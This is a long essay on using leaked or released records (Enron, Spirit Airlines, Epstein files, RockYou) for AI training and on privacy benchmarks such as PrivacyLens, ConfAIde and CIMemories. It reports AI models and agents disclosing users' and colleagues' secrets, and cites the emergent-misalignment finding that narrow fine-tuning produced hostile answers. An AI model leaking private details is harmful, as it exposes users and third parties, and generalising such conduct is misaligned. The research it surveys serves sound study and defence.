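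The Council's October text would also make it easier for companies to refuse requests as unfounded or excessive, according to Cornelißen. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. The European Trade Union Institute concludes in a study, summarised by Turki in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

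## What privacy norms models learn

Training on private records might teach a model to handle private information badly, even if the developer has a legal right to use the records. An assistant could learn to treat secrets as ordinary text and later repeat its own users' secrets. This claim is easy to confuse with two others about exposed records, but each needs different evidence. In the table, a matched model is one trained the same way but without the records.

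| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model stores facts from the records | It reproduces details more often if they were in its training data | Fairly good for contact details in Enron's email |
| The model learns how people write in private | It predicts new office email better than a matched model does | Suggestive: training on the Pile helped, but EleutherAI trained no matched model |
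| The model learns that it is acceptable to pass such information on | It discloses more than a matched model in unrelated situations | Indirect |

Extraction tests are weak evidence for the third claim, because a model could reproduce a trader's phone number from its training data and still keep a user's diagnosis out of an email. A model could also disclose private information inappropriately without having trained on any leaked records.

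Training on exposed mail may not teach a model indiscretion. The analyst in the opening example told someone on the same team that a colleague was in hospital. The breach came later, when an agency posted the mailbox online, and nothing in the email's text shows that. A model that learns to predict the email is learning from a fairly normal exchange between colleagues. Office mail also includes gossip, but some messages ask the reader to keep something quiet, so the effect could go either way.

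### How a test of discretion works

Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, give the example of John, who asks an AI assistant to help him email his manager. While gathering material, the assistant finds in John's calendar that he is talking to other companies about a new job. If it mentioned this in the email, the five parameters of contextual integrity would be:

| Parameter | John's email |
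|---|---|
| Sender | John, through his assistant |
| Recipient | His manager |
| Subject | John |
| Type of information | His talks with other employers |
| Transmission principle | Taken from his calendar without his explicit consent |

Changing one parameter can make the same sentence acceptable. For example, John might be happy for the assistant to tell his wife. Shao and colleagues point out that the email would also be acceptable if the information came from the transcript of a meeting the manager had attended. A filter that looks for sensitive words would treat all three messages alike.

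The assistant could also ask John what he wants. Asking him would be less useful if the calendar mentioned a colleague's operation, because John can't consent for the colleague. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests models on situations where one disclosure affects several people's privacy.

The PrivacyLens benchmark has 493 situations drawn from US privacy rules, studies of vulnerable groups and crowdworkers' suggestions. GPT-4 turned each one into a short story, and then into a simulated record of an assistant searching a user's calendar, email or notes, so the test needs no real person's mail. The record stops just before the last step, and the model under test writes the final message.

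### Right answers, wrong messages

Shao and colleagues also asked each model directly whether sharing the information would be acceptable. The stronger models did far better on this question than on writing the message, but the weaker ones did not:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Messages that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.57% | 26.37% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.80% | 38.34% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 94.32% | 36.51% |
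| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 31.44% | 21.30% |

The smaller Llama model did worst on the questions but leaked least, partly because it was less helpful. Instructing GPT-4 to protect privacy reduced its leak rate only to 24.54%.

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap using an earlier benchmark, ConfAIde. The test used 270 stories, written with GPT-4's help, in which one person tells a second a secret, and the second then meets a third person who might benefit from hearing it. The model had to write what the second person should say. ChatGPT revealed the secret at least once in ten attempts in 93% of the stories, and GPT-4 did so in 22%. When asked whether sharing the secret would be all right, ChatGPT answered wrongly in only 4% of the stories and GPT-4 in 6%.

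In ConfAIde's hardest task, a model summarises a meeting for everyone who attended. Early in the meeting, some participants discuss a secret about a colleague who joins later, such as a health problem or a surprise party. GPT-4 put the secret in 39% of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57%, despite instructions to preserve privacy. In 10% of its summaries, GPT-4 also left out information that everyone needed, so it wasn't just including everything.

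These results don't quite prove that the models knew the norm and ignored it. In both benchmarks, the correct answer to every direct question was "no", so a model that called every disclosure unacceptable would have scored 100% without understanding any of the situations. A fairer test would include acceptable disclosures, such as telling John's manager something the manager already knows.

Still, the inconsistency matters to users, who need the assistant to write discreet messages as well as recognise them. Mireshghallah and colleagues examined the reasoning ChatGPT wrote before revealing secrets. In 51.2% of these failures, the reasoning included a statement that privacy matters, but the reply revealed the secret anyway. In another 38.3%, the reasoning relied on the false assumption that the listener already knew the secret. One plausible explanation is that a direct question focuses the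 model on the disclosure, whereas a request for an email focuses it on finishing the email.

### Assistants that remember everything

Both benchmarks usually test one secret at a time. An assistant that stores months of conversations has many more to protect, and the same detail may be necessary in one message but inappropriate in the next.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people. Each had about 147 personal details and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or explaining symptoms to emergency room staff. On average, about seven of the details were necessary for a task and about 84 were inappropriate to reveal. The researchers measured completeness (the share of necessary details that a model included) and violations. They counted a detail as violated if the model revealed it in any task where it was inappropriate, even once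 in five attempts at the task.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3, 32 billion parameters | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o had the fewest violations but left out more than half of what the recipients needed. One of the failures was a message to emergency room staff that mentioned a withheld $3,500 bonus.

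GPT-5's 25% violation rate is the share of details it leaked at least once over the whole test, not the share of its messages that leaked something. It had leaked 0.1% of the details after one attempt at one task, 9.6% after one attempt at each of 40 tasks, and 25.1% after five attempts at each. If a detail has probability *p* of leaking in each message, the chance that it leaks at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per message, the chance is 87% over 200 messages. A short trial can therefore greatly understate how much an assistant will leak over a year of use.

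Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's violations only by making its messages less complete. Larger Qwen-3 models did better, up to a point. Reasoning before answering was more promising, since it reduced one Qwen-3 model's violations and left its messages almost as complete.

GPT-5, rather than people, labelled the details in this test. It played three characters with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This limits the test to fairly clear cases. The researchers then scored GPT-5 against its own labels, which may have inflated its score. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that much of the released dataset has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some labels may be missing deliberately, because the researchers left ambiguous details unlabelled, an average of about 56 of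 the 147 for each task.

### Agents in 2026

Newer tests give agents longer jobs. *Capable but Careless* (2026) presents AgentCIBench, in which an agent works across several applications and must share some information while withholding the rest. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a benchmark for company agents that work from retrieved documents found that larger models and deeper reasoning did not solve the problem. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that making fixed tests live, so that agents interact, revealed substantially higher risks.

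*Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to reveal sensitive information after seeing other agents do so. This effect came from what the agents read while working, not from their training data. An agent working in a mailbox full of gossip might therefore become less discreet even if its developer had never trained it on real mail.

The scores above don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to how often those models leak. But in May 2026, *It Takes Two* (Park, Yeo and colleagues) still described frontier models as unreliable in deciding what to disclose.

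### How closely the tests follow the theory

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, accuse AI researchers of "CI-washing", or using the name of contextual integrity without applying its basic tenets. Some of ConfAIde's simpler questions are open to this criticism because they give the type of information, who collects it and why, but not who sends it or on what condition.

Franchi, Choksi and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, make similar criticisms in *Reinforcing privacy reasoning in LLMs via normative simulacra from fiction* (2026). They argue that many tests rely on vague labels such as "sensitive" and use transmission principles inconsistently. Computer scientists also tend to leave out the theory's later steps, such as asking whose interests a new flow serves. A test with one correct answer for each case usually skips those steps.

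The scoring also has errors. Franchi and colleagues read 50 PrivacyLens cases in which an automated judge had checked three versions of a model for leaks. The judge was wrong about at least one version in 40% of the cases, so at least 13% of its 150 decisions were wrong. The original researchers had used a different judge, which agreed with people 92% of the time. Some of the stories also contradicted themselves. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu warn that small changes in wording or in the order of the options can affect a model's answers too.

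These criticisms give more reason to doubt high scores than low ones. Telling a hospital about someone's withheld bonus is a mistake on any sensible theory of privacy. But a model that leaks less may just have learned to say less, and a difference of a few percentage points between two models could easily be noise.

### Training models to be discreet

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and Abdelnabi (2025) tried to train discretion directly, using about 700 synthetic examples. They prompted the model to reason about which information suited the situation before it answered, then strengthened this reasoning with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the same approach.

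Paper Notes' summary of the paper gives these results on invented test cases. Each cell shows the share of answers before and after training:

| Model | Left out everything inappropriate | Included everything needed | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 46.9% → 75.0% | 62.5% → 67.2% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 51.6% → 78.1% | 67.2% → 64.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |
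| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 38.8% → 89.1% | 67.3% → 82.8% | 24.5% → 73.4% |

Only the 14-billion-parameter model became less useful, and only slightly. The improvement also carried over to PrivacyLens, which is evidence that the training taught a general skill and not just familiarity with its examples. The smaller Qwen model still leaked in 33.7% of the PrivacyLens cases, down from 50.3%.

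The reasoning prompt also reduced leaks without any training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's leak rate on PrivacyLens fell from 30.4% to 23.1%, and its helpfulness rose from 2.49 to 2.69 out of 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's leak rate fell from 37.3% to 25.3%, but its helpfulness also fell, from 2.84 to 2.72. Microsoft reports a larger improvement from PrivacyChecker, an add-on for agents that cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.06% to 8.32%. However, Park and colleagues warn that existing remedies often make models worse at their tasks. How much a method hurts task performance seems to depend on whether it teaches the model what to include as well as what to leave out.

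Franchi and colleagues instead trained models on ten novels, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *1984*. A language model extracted 11,498 social norms and 1,241 flows of information from the books. The researchers first trained models to imitate this analysis, then used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that fitted the right novel's norms better than another's. Half of the reward was *r* − λ*w*, limited to between 0 and 1, where *r* is the fit with the right novel, *w* is the fit with a randomly chosen wrong one, and λ was 1 in the main experiment. If *Pride and Prejudice* were the right novel, reasoning with a fit of 0.8 for it and 0.5 for *1984* would score 0.3. A vague rule such as "keep secrets" fits both novels, so it would score low.

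Imitation alone made most of the models withhold more information, but it didn't make them better at judging whether a disclosure complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. After reinforcement learning, the main model got the best score on that task, and its ratings matched people's privacy expectations most closely. On most other tests it did about the same as before or slightly worse. The experiment suggests that text about how people treat information can change how a model treats it. But the novels came with explicit analysis of their norms, which a folder of raw email lacks.

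### Harmless data that makes models indiscreet

None of these studies compared the discretion of otherwise identical models trained with and without exposed records. In a related experiment, *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested how other kinds of fine-tuning data affect privacy.

Researchers wrote two versions of 3,000 invented exchanges with an office assistant. In one, the assistant used any email or file it considered relevant without asking. In the other, it did the same jobs equally well but asked the user before looking. Neither version contained a privacy violation. Models trained on the first version lost an average of 70.2% of their accuracy on PrivacyLens, as in a fall from 90% to 27%, while models trained on the second lost less than 1.5%. This version of the test was multiple choice, so it is closer to answering direct questions than to writing a message.

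Goel and colleagues then tried more ordinary training data:

| Fine-tuning data | Loss of accuracy, GPT-4.1 mini | Loss of accuracy, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional situations | 20.4% | 24.3% |
| The same, plus invented demographic details | 22.1% | 33.3% |
| The same, plus invented demographic and financial details | 24.2% | 28.5% |
| Real customer support conversations | 18.9% | 17.1% |
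| Computer code with debugging messages | 18.8% | 20.2% |

School maths problems had almost no effect. The models' scores on standard tests of safety and general ability also barely changed, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

The rows with added personal details are the most relevant to exposed records. The conversations did not use these details, yet the models became less discreet. But adding the details increased the effect only slightly for GPT-4.1 mini, and adding financial details reduced it for GPT-4o mini. Training on debugging code, which contains no private information, had about as much effect as training on customer support conversations. Private information in the training data is therefore not necessary for the effect and may not be its main cause.

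Goel and colleagues found that the conversations that pushed a model furthest from protecting privacy were mostly long, personal accounts of feelings and experiences, to which the assistant responded with sympathy. Removing the worst tenth of the examples reduced GPT-4o mini's loss of accuracy from 24.3% to 14.9%. Brief, businesslike exchanges tended to push the other way, even if they contained personal facts. Most office email is closer to this second kind, which is mildly reassuring.

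The way a developer rewards an agent may affect the privacy norms it learns more than whose mail it reads. ART·E, the agent trained on Enron mailboxes, earned rewards for correct answers, which resembles the version of the office assistant that used whatever it found. But Goel and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether ART·E's training had the same effect.

### From a few examples to general habits

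In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class. So the models seem to have generalised from what the examples implied about the assistant's conduct, not from the code itself. By the same reasoning, examples of an assistant betraying confidences would be more dangerous to train on than email that people wrote to one another.

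The Enron emails make up only 0.14% of the Pile's weighted data, which makes a strong effect on a model's general habits less likely. But they still number more than 500,000, compared with the 3,000 exchanges Goel and colleagues used. A bigger difference is that fine-tuning comes last and shows the model how an assistant behaves, while the Pile's emails come early and involve no assistant.

Later training can also change a model's behaviour broadly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but it did not improve the results of separate audits.

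These results fit the view EleutherAI gave when it released the Pile, that models must be able to read bad material without adopting it. People who work with confidential files manage this, and a model that had never seen confidential information might be worse at recognising it. But the Claude experiments were about ethical dilemmas, and in PrivacyLens and CIMemories, models with plenty of safety training still leaked private information.

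### A direct test

A controlled experiment could settle whether exposed records make a model less discreet:

1. Train several small models on the Pile without the Enron emails.
2. Train matched models with the emails, at their original share and at larger ones, such as 1% and 5%.
3. Train a third group with the same amount of office mail from volunteers who agreed to its use.
4. Give every model the same later training in following instructions.
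5. Have each model write messages in invented workplaces, and have people who don't know which model wrote them check for missing and inappropriate details.

The third group is needed to separate the effects of exposed mail from those of office mail in general. A model can't detect whether the writers consented, so any difference between the second and third groups would have to come from the text. Volunteers might write more carefully, for example.

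The test would need far more cases than the 493 in PrivacyLens. If two models each leak in about 26% of those cases, the margin of error for the difference between them is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.26 × 0.74 / 493), or about 5.5 percentage points. An effect from 0.14% of the training data could easily be smaller than that. With 5,000 cases, the margin would be about 1.7 points.

*Privacy Bias in Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2026) compares a model's rating of how appropriate an information flow is with the expected rating. This additional measure could reveal a shift in the norms a model expresses even if its messages did not change.

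### Teaching discretion with exposed mail

A benchmark such as EnronQA tests whether a system finds the right answer in a mailbox, but not whether the person asking should have it. Suppose an analyst's delivery was late because a colleague was in hospital. A system asked about the delay could get full marks for mentioning the hospital stay, even if in real use that answer would go to the customer.

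A benchmark could test discretion by asking the same question on behalf of different people. An analyst's manager might need to know that a member of the team is away, while a customer needs only a new delivery date. *SARA* and its successor penalise search engines for showing sensitive emails, which suggests that exposed mail can support this kind of scoring. A model could learn discretion from such a benchmark even if the people who wrote the emails had not agreed to their use, because consent would not affect the scores.

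The right answers are hard to determine for real mail. Only the man in hospital knows whether he would mind his manager or a customer hearing about his operation, so benchmark makers would have to guess. In an invented workplace, the writer can decide what the man would want. Labelling real mail would also make its most private passages easier to find, as the labels in *SARA*'s successor do.

A better use of real email would be to learn what kinds of secrets people mention in passing, and then write about fictional people with the same kinds of secrets. The Avocado licence, which forbids quoting messages but permits invented examples, already allows something close to this.

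## Whose permission could count: the cases compared

The table compares the main cases by who decided whether a developer was allowed to use the exposed mail, and by how much say the people in the records had.

| Case | Route | Who permitted the release | Who could object | Removals | AI use | Could people withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | Regulatory release | FERC | Companies for seven days beforehand; anyone in the files for ten days afterwards | 29,085 documents permanently, and others from later copies | Training, benchmarks, practice for agents | From some copies |
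| Tobacco documents | Lawsuits and settlement | The companies, under the settlement | Anyone who finds their details in the archive | Some personal details | Training, benchmarks | From the archive, not from older copies |
| RockYou passwords | Theft | Nobody | Nobody | None from the circulating list | Training and testing password models | No |
| Epstein files | Act of Congress | Congress | Victims, mostly after publication | Victims' details, with many errors, and thousands of faulty files | Search tools, at least one small model | From the department's website |
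| ChatGPT conversations | Discovery | The court | OpenAI; two users tried to intervene and failed | Names, contact details, identifying numbers | None: evidence only | No |
| Spirit messages | Bankruptcy sale | Spirit and the court | Unions and others in the bankruptcy case | Personnel, medical and disciplinary records; identifying details before transfer | Google plans to train models | No known procedure for individuals |
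| Avocado emails | Licence from a liquidator | Sherwood Partners | No known procedure for employees | Investors' emails, some redaction | Research on search and classification | Only Sherwood and the distributor can recall copies |

### "It was already public"

Requiring permission to use public records gives power to people with something to hide, which is one good reason to let anyone use them for any purpose. If readers of the Enron emails had needed the traders' agreement, FERC's release would have been pointless. Another reason is that nobody can list in advance everything a record will be useful for. On this view, a society settles the privacy question once, when it decides whether to publish, and doesn't restrict what readers do with the records afterwards.

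The argument that records can be used because they are publicly available works well for journalists searching the Epstein files for his associates, but not for RockYou's passwords, which are just as easy to download although nobody with authority published them. The argument therefore has to rest on a lawful decision to publish, not on availability. Even then, the people who made that decision may not have considered later uses. FERC weighed Enron employees' privacy against the public's need for evidence about power prices, but not against the benefit of building better email assistants.

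People's objections also depend on how others use public material. In research that Pennekamp and colleagues review, Twitter users were much less comfortable with researchers studying their entire history than with them studying isolated posts. A corpus sorted by mailbox, like Enron's, is closer to an entire history.

Paullada and colleagues describe how data can be reused for purposes far from the original one. The US National Institutes of Health collected data from the Gila River Indian Community, where diabetes is common. The data became the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which programmers have used thousands of times as a practice exercise, often to refine algorithms that have nothing to do with diabetes. The community had taken part in research on an illness that was harming it, but the research led to no significant fall in its rates of obesity or diabetes.

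### The organisation that holds the records

A company can base its claim to give permission on more than its ownership of the servers. Its staff write the messages as part of their work, and it has to be able to pass on its records without a staff vote. For example, a firm that took over an airline's routes would need the old correspondence with airports. In a bankruptcy, selling records also helps to pay creditors, who may include the staff.

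But Spirit protected its staff less carefully than its customers. It kept passenger profiles and about 50.2 million loyalty programme records out of the August sale, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), but included its personnel files. A company that is closing has much less reason to treat its staff's messages with care than a working company, which wants to keep its staff and hire others. Sherwood had even weaker ties to Avocado's employees yet imposed far stricter terms, so a custodian can protect people reasonably well without being entitled to consent for them.

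*Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007) describes consent as a way to waive particular rights and obligations. If that is right, people can presumably waive only what others owe to them. Spirit could give up its copyright claims and its trade secrets. In the invented example from Spirit's crew schedule, a manager has a duty to keep quiet about the heart surgery of Maria Keller's father. Spirit could not waive that duty, because the manager owes it to the Kellers.

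### Every author

Medical researchers have argued about a similar question for years, because they too want to reuse records created for another purpose. Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian think patients have a duty to allow it, much as a passer-by has a duty to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond. They argue that the benefits are large and the main drawback is a small risk to privacy. They estimate that a given person has a 0.02% chance each year of having their record exposed by a breach at an American health care provider. They also worry about consent bias, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse. They conclude that ethics committees should normally allow minimally risky uses without consent.

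Ploug (2020) replies in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* that this confuses rescue with generosity. A passer-by has to save a drowning child, but doesn't have to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing, even if the unicorn is cheap and would delight the child. Research may also come to nothing, and there are surer ways to prevent harm. Using health records without consent risks privacy breaches and the loss of patients' trust. In studies that Ploug cites, 12% to 15% of patients withhold information from health staff because of privacy concerns.

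The reply is even stronger for office mail. A hospital's records might lead to a treatment that saves lives, whereas Spirit's might make Google's models better at office work, which has some value but is closer to the unicorn.

How much consent bias matters depends on the task. Suppose one employee in ten has made a formal complaint, and 30% of those employees agree to share their mail, compared with 70% of everyone else. Complainants would make up under 5% of the people in the dataset. This would badly distort a study of workplace harassment, but would probably make little difference to an agent learning to fill gaps in a crew schedule.

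A more basic difficulty is that consent covers very little. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) points out that agreeing to an action doesn't mean agreeing to its consequences or to closely related proposals. A patient may agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news. Likewise, an employee who agrees to "AI training" may not have agreed to a model repeating her phone number, or to the buyer passing her mail to another firm.

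That is a good argument against assuming that a signature settles the question of consent. It does not help justify what EleutherAI and the makers of password models did, because they had no signatures.

### People the records describe

Some medical research already treats a participant's relatives as participants. According to *Privacy and Ethics in Pediatric Environmental Health Research*, if information about the relatives is private and identifiable, researchers may ask an ethics board to waive the relatives' consent, but they must justify the waiver. The man in hospital from the opening example and Keller's father are in much the same position as those relatives.

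However, giving a veto to everyone mentioned would be unworkable. Epstein's friends and the officials who decided whether to charge him appear in other people's records, and many of them would refuse permission.

A person can have a claim over how a developer uses a record without having a veto. The man in hospital needs the developer to leave out his operation or make sure nobody can tell it was his, and the developer can do either without finding him. Larson and Leach did something similar when they replaced the personal details in the tobacco benchmarks. The man's claim is strong because his operation has nothing to do with power prices. An official's claim to have a friendship with Epstein removed from the files is weak because the friendship is part of the reason for publishing them.

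### Unions, tribes and assemblies

Using people's data can harm their whole group, even if each of them consents. Tsosie, Yracheta and Dickenson (2019), in *Overvaluing individual consent ignores risks to tribal participants*, make this argument about tribal members who live outside their communities, whose participation in genetic studies can create risks for the entire tribe. Similarly, what Spirit's messages reveal about how cabin crew organise could weaken the position of flight attendants who never wrote a message.

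A union can also get results that one person's refusal can't, but it needs an organised group to represent. *Group Risks, Risks to Groups, and Group Engagement in Genetics Research* (2007) distinguishes harm to people because they belong to a group from harm to a structured group, which has an organisation and interests of its own. Spirit's flight attendants were a structured group, but nobody could bargain for RockYou's users because all they shared was the use of a website.

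Even at Spirit, the flight attendants' union represented a small share of the people in the data. It had roughly 5,600 flight attendants there at one point before the shutdown, according to Skift's *Largest flight attendants union backs JetBlue Spirit merger*. The records came from 80,000 email accounts, so if each of those flight attendants had an account, they would have held about 7% of the total.

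Critics of group consent in genetics raise two further problems. *Groups as gatekeepers to genomic research* argues that researchers can't identify the group they are really studying until the research begins. If they ask a familiar social group instead, they may expose that group to risks that its approval can't prevent. *Group identity and human diversity* asks what would make a group's permission informed or voluntary, and whether the group could withdraw it. Spirit's unions were well informed, but they bargained knowing that the judge might approve the sale anyway, so dropping their objections was closer to settling a dispute than to consenting. The flight attendants' union also had not asked for the power to permit training. It wrote in the filing quoted by Hong that "the flight attendants' interest is in confidentiality."

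People who respect their leaders may still want to decide for themselves. In *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model*, a study in a Yoruba community in Nigeria, 80% of the researchers and three of the four elders thought individuals were free to make their own choice, regardless of what the community's ruler approved. *Consent Requirements for Testing Health Policies* found that most experts interviewed in Germany would let elected representatives decide about a policy experiment if its benefits outweighed its risks, while those in Tanzania preferred leaders and local people to consent jointly, to limit political pressure.

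Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose an assembly that could act for people without a union. An authority would choose its members by lot, as some countries do for citizens' assemblies, which typically have 30 to 200 people. Companies and independent experts would explain a plan to the members, who would accept it, reject it or set conditions. A recommendation would need at least 75% support.

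In one of their invented cases, several websites want to sell users' old photos to an AI start-up. The assembly includes people who never used the sites, since they may appear in other people's photos. It refuses the sale because users who agreed to "sharing data with third parties" could not have foreseen generative AI. The case is invented, so it doesn't predict what a real assembly would decide about Enron's emails or RockYou's passwords. But the assembly does include people like the man in hospital, whom a union or employer would overlook.

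An assembly's approval still wouldn't be consent from everyone in the data, since up to a quarter of its own members could disagree. O'Neill suggests two stages, first public consent to the system for handling data and then limited individual consent to particular uses. Iceland's deCODE project, which linked health, genetic and family records, used such a process, though critics objected to how it ran the public stage. O'Neill also thinks people need simple ways to check that a data holder does only what they agreed to. Spirit's terms include a monitor but apparently give former employees no way to check for themselves.

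### A review board in place of consent

*Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* compares 14 sets of national and international guidelines on when researchers may proceed without consent. All 14 require that the research would otherwise be impracticable and that it poses no more than minimal risk. Two other criteria that suit company records well appear in only one set each. One is that there is no reason to think people would have refused, and the other is that commercial use of the data does not deprive them of financial benefits. Spirit's sale would have failed the first of these two once the union's president said that flight attendants did not consent.

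A board can do this job well for a particular project. It can ask who will see RockYou's passwords, whether those people will link the passwords to email addresses, and when they will delete the data. It can't do the same for an open release like the Enron emails, because nobody knows who will download them or why. Avocado's arrangement is better in this respect, since each user has to sign the licence and get whatever approval their institution requires.

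American boards are also told to compare a study's risks with its benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge it may produce. According to *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research*, these rules do not require that unconsented use of data benefit the public. The paper explains that researchers commonly used medical records without consent until the late 1970s, which seemed safe because most of these researchers were health professionals with strong duties of confidentiality. A developer who downloads a corpus usually has no such duty.

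Review can replace consent only to the extent that the reviewer is responsible for the people who were not asked. Ploug argues that ethics committees cannot adequately protect individuals' values and interests. At Spirit, the court's ombudsman assessed the risks to customers but not to employees, whom her role did not cover. In the ChatGPT case, the judges had power over how the lawyers used the conversations, but their job was to decide what evidence the lawsuit needed.

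### Authors who are missing, dead or guilty

Organisations tend to call consent impossible when they mean that they can't reach everyone. Spirit had addresses for tens of thousands of people. If it had asked a random 400 of them, and all had replied, it could have estimated to within about five percentage points what share objected. The judge would then have known roughly how many people objected and to what, though the replies wouldn't have been consent from the rest.

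People may object to one user of their records and not another. *Ten (not so) simple rules for clinical trial data-sharing* recommends announcing each reuse on a website whose address participants already have, and removing the data of anyone who objects. It notes that some objections concern a type of user, such as industry, or a purely commercial purpose. A Spirit pilot might accept a university study of flight delays but refuse to help train Google's models. The addresses of job applicants in the tobacco files are decades old, so removing personal details is more realistic than trying to contact everyone.

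People who have died can't be asked for consent, but some claims survive them. Henrietta Lacks's tissue became the source of a hugely profitable cell line without her knowledge or consent. *Our Theater of Anonymity* recounts that the dispute ended only in 2023, when her family settled with a technology company. The case suggests that relatives can have a claim decades later, but not that they could have consented for her. Heirs are in an even weaker position with old letters. A letter in the tobacco archive may describe a neighbour who is still alive, and the writer's children may not know it exists. The living neighbour's privacy should therefore count for more than the heirs' permission.

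Epstein would presumably have refused permission to publish his emails, as would some of Enron's traders. Letting such refusals block the use of messages as evidence would reward concealment. But a trader who manipulated power prices gave up, at most, his claim to keep the scheme secret. He still had a claim to privacy about his child's illness, and the child certainly did. Most of the people in Enron's mailboxes were not accused of anything.

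### When the authors disagree

Suppose the analyst agrees to share an email thread but her colleague refuses. Deleting his messages isn't enough, because her replies quote them and her answers may reveal what he asked.

Geneticists face the same problem. O'Neill describes a young person whose positive test for Huntington's disease shows that a parent without symptoms will develop it too, though nobody asked the parent. O'Neill still rejects a rule that relatives must consent, because it would prevent people from learning about their own health. The analyst has no comparable need to put a thread into a training corpus, so she should normally respect her colleague's refusal. If she wanted to publish the thread to expose a fraud, she would have a much better case for overriding him.

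A developer can respect refusals and still have a usable dataset. If 5% of staff object and are spread evenly, it could keep about 90% of two-person conversations and 77% of five-person ones, far more than if everyone had to agree in advance. But this depends on treating silence as permission, and O'Neill warns that people may stay silent because they are afraid to object.

### From accountability to a commercial product

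FERC, Congress and the tobacco settlement opened records so that the public could judge someone's conduct. A developer can fairly point out that none of them banned other uses, and that training a model takes nothing away from the public record. But the lack of a ban does not amount to permission on behalf of the people affected. By O'Neill's reasoning, someone who agreed to publication so that others could check a regulator's findings would not have agreed to the records being used to train an email assistant.

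Some products serve the purpose for which the records were disclosed. Enron's emails have influenced software that companies use to detect fraud, and people who wanted the emails published to expose fraud have a reason to welcome that software. A product unrelated to the reason for disclosure, such as the creative writing model trained on Epstein's emails, needs its own justification. For example, its developer could remove personal details thoroughly enough to leave nobody worse off, or ask people for permission.

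People easily lose track of a dataset's original purpose as it is shared and reused. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) explains that shared brain data usually comes with agreements meant to hold later users to what participants consented to. Developers then combine decades of datasets collected for different purposes, so it is hard to relate the model to anyone's original consent. The Enron emails came with no such agreement. Bendersky and colleagues, like the makers of the Pile, wrongly state that the emails came from discovery in Enron's bankruptcy.

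### Does testing need less permission?

Testing seems to impose less on the people whose records are used than training does. It doesn't change the model, usually needs fewer records, and makes withdrawal easier. If ten people each withdrew one email from the 1,702 in *SARA*, a classifier's accuracy would change by at most 0.6 percentage points. Removing ten emails from a trained model might require retraining it. A company that tested a tool on a secure copy of Spirit's mail and published only the scores would therefore need less permission than Google does for training.

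A public benchmark can intrude more than training does, because people read and label its records, whereas few people will ever read a particular email in the Pile. The permission needed should depend mainly on who can see the records and whether anyone can get them back, and less on whether the developer is training or testing.

### What objectors achieved

Spirit's unions achieved the most, because they objected before Google had the data, while a judge could still refuse the sale. Smalley reports that Google agreed to leave out identity documents, medical records and disciplinary records, though most of the email and chat stayed in.

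Enron's employees had to object after publication. FERC withheld about a fifth of the documents people asked it to remove, and Carnegie Mellon later deleted some messages, but copies elsewhere did not change. Copies also remained elsewhere when the Justice Department took down Epstein files. DukeMTMC, a computer vision dataset made from footage of people on Duke University's campus, came down in June 2019 after press reports. Paullada and colleagues noted the following year that copies and derivatives were still available and that researchers were still publishing work based on them.

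RockYou's users got nothing comparable, since the company's settlement did not remove any passwords from the circulating list. To have a password removed, a user would first have to tell a stranger which one was theirs.
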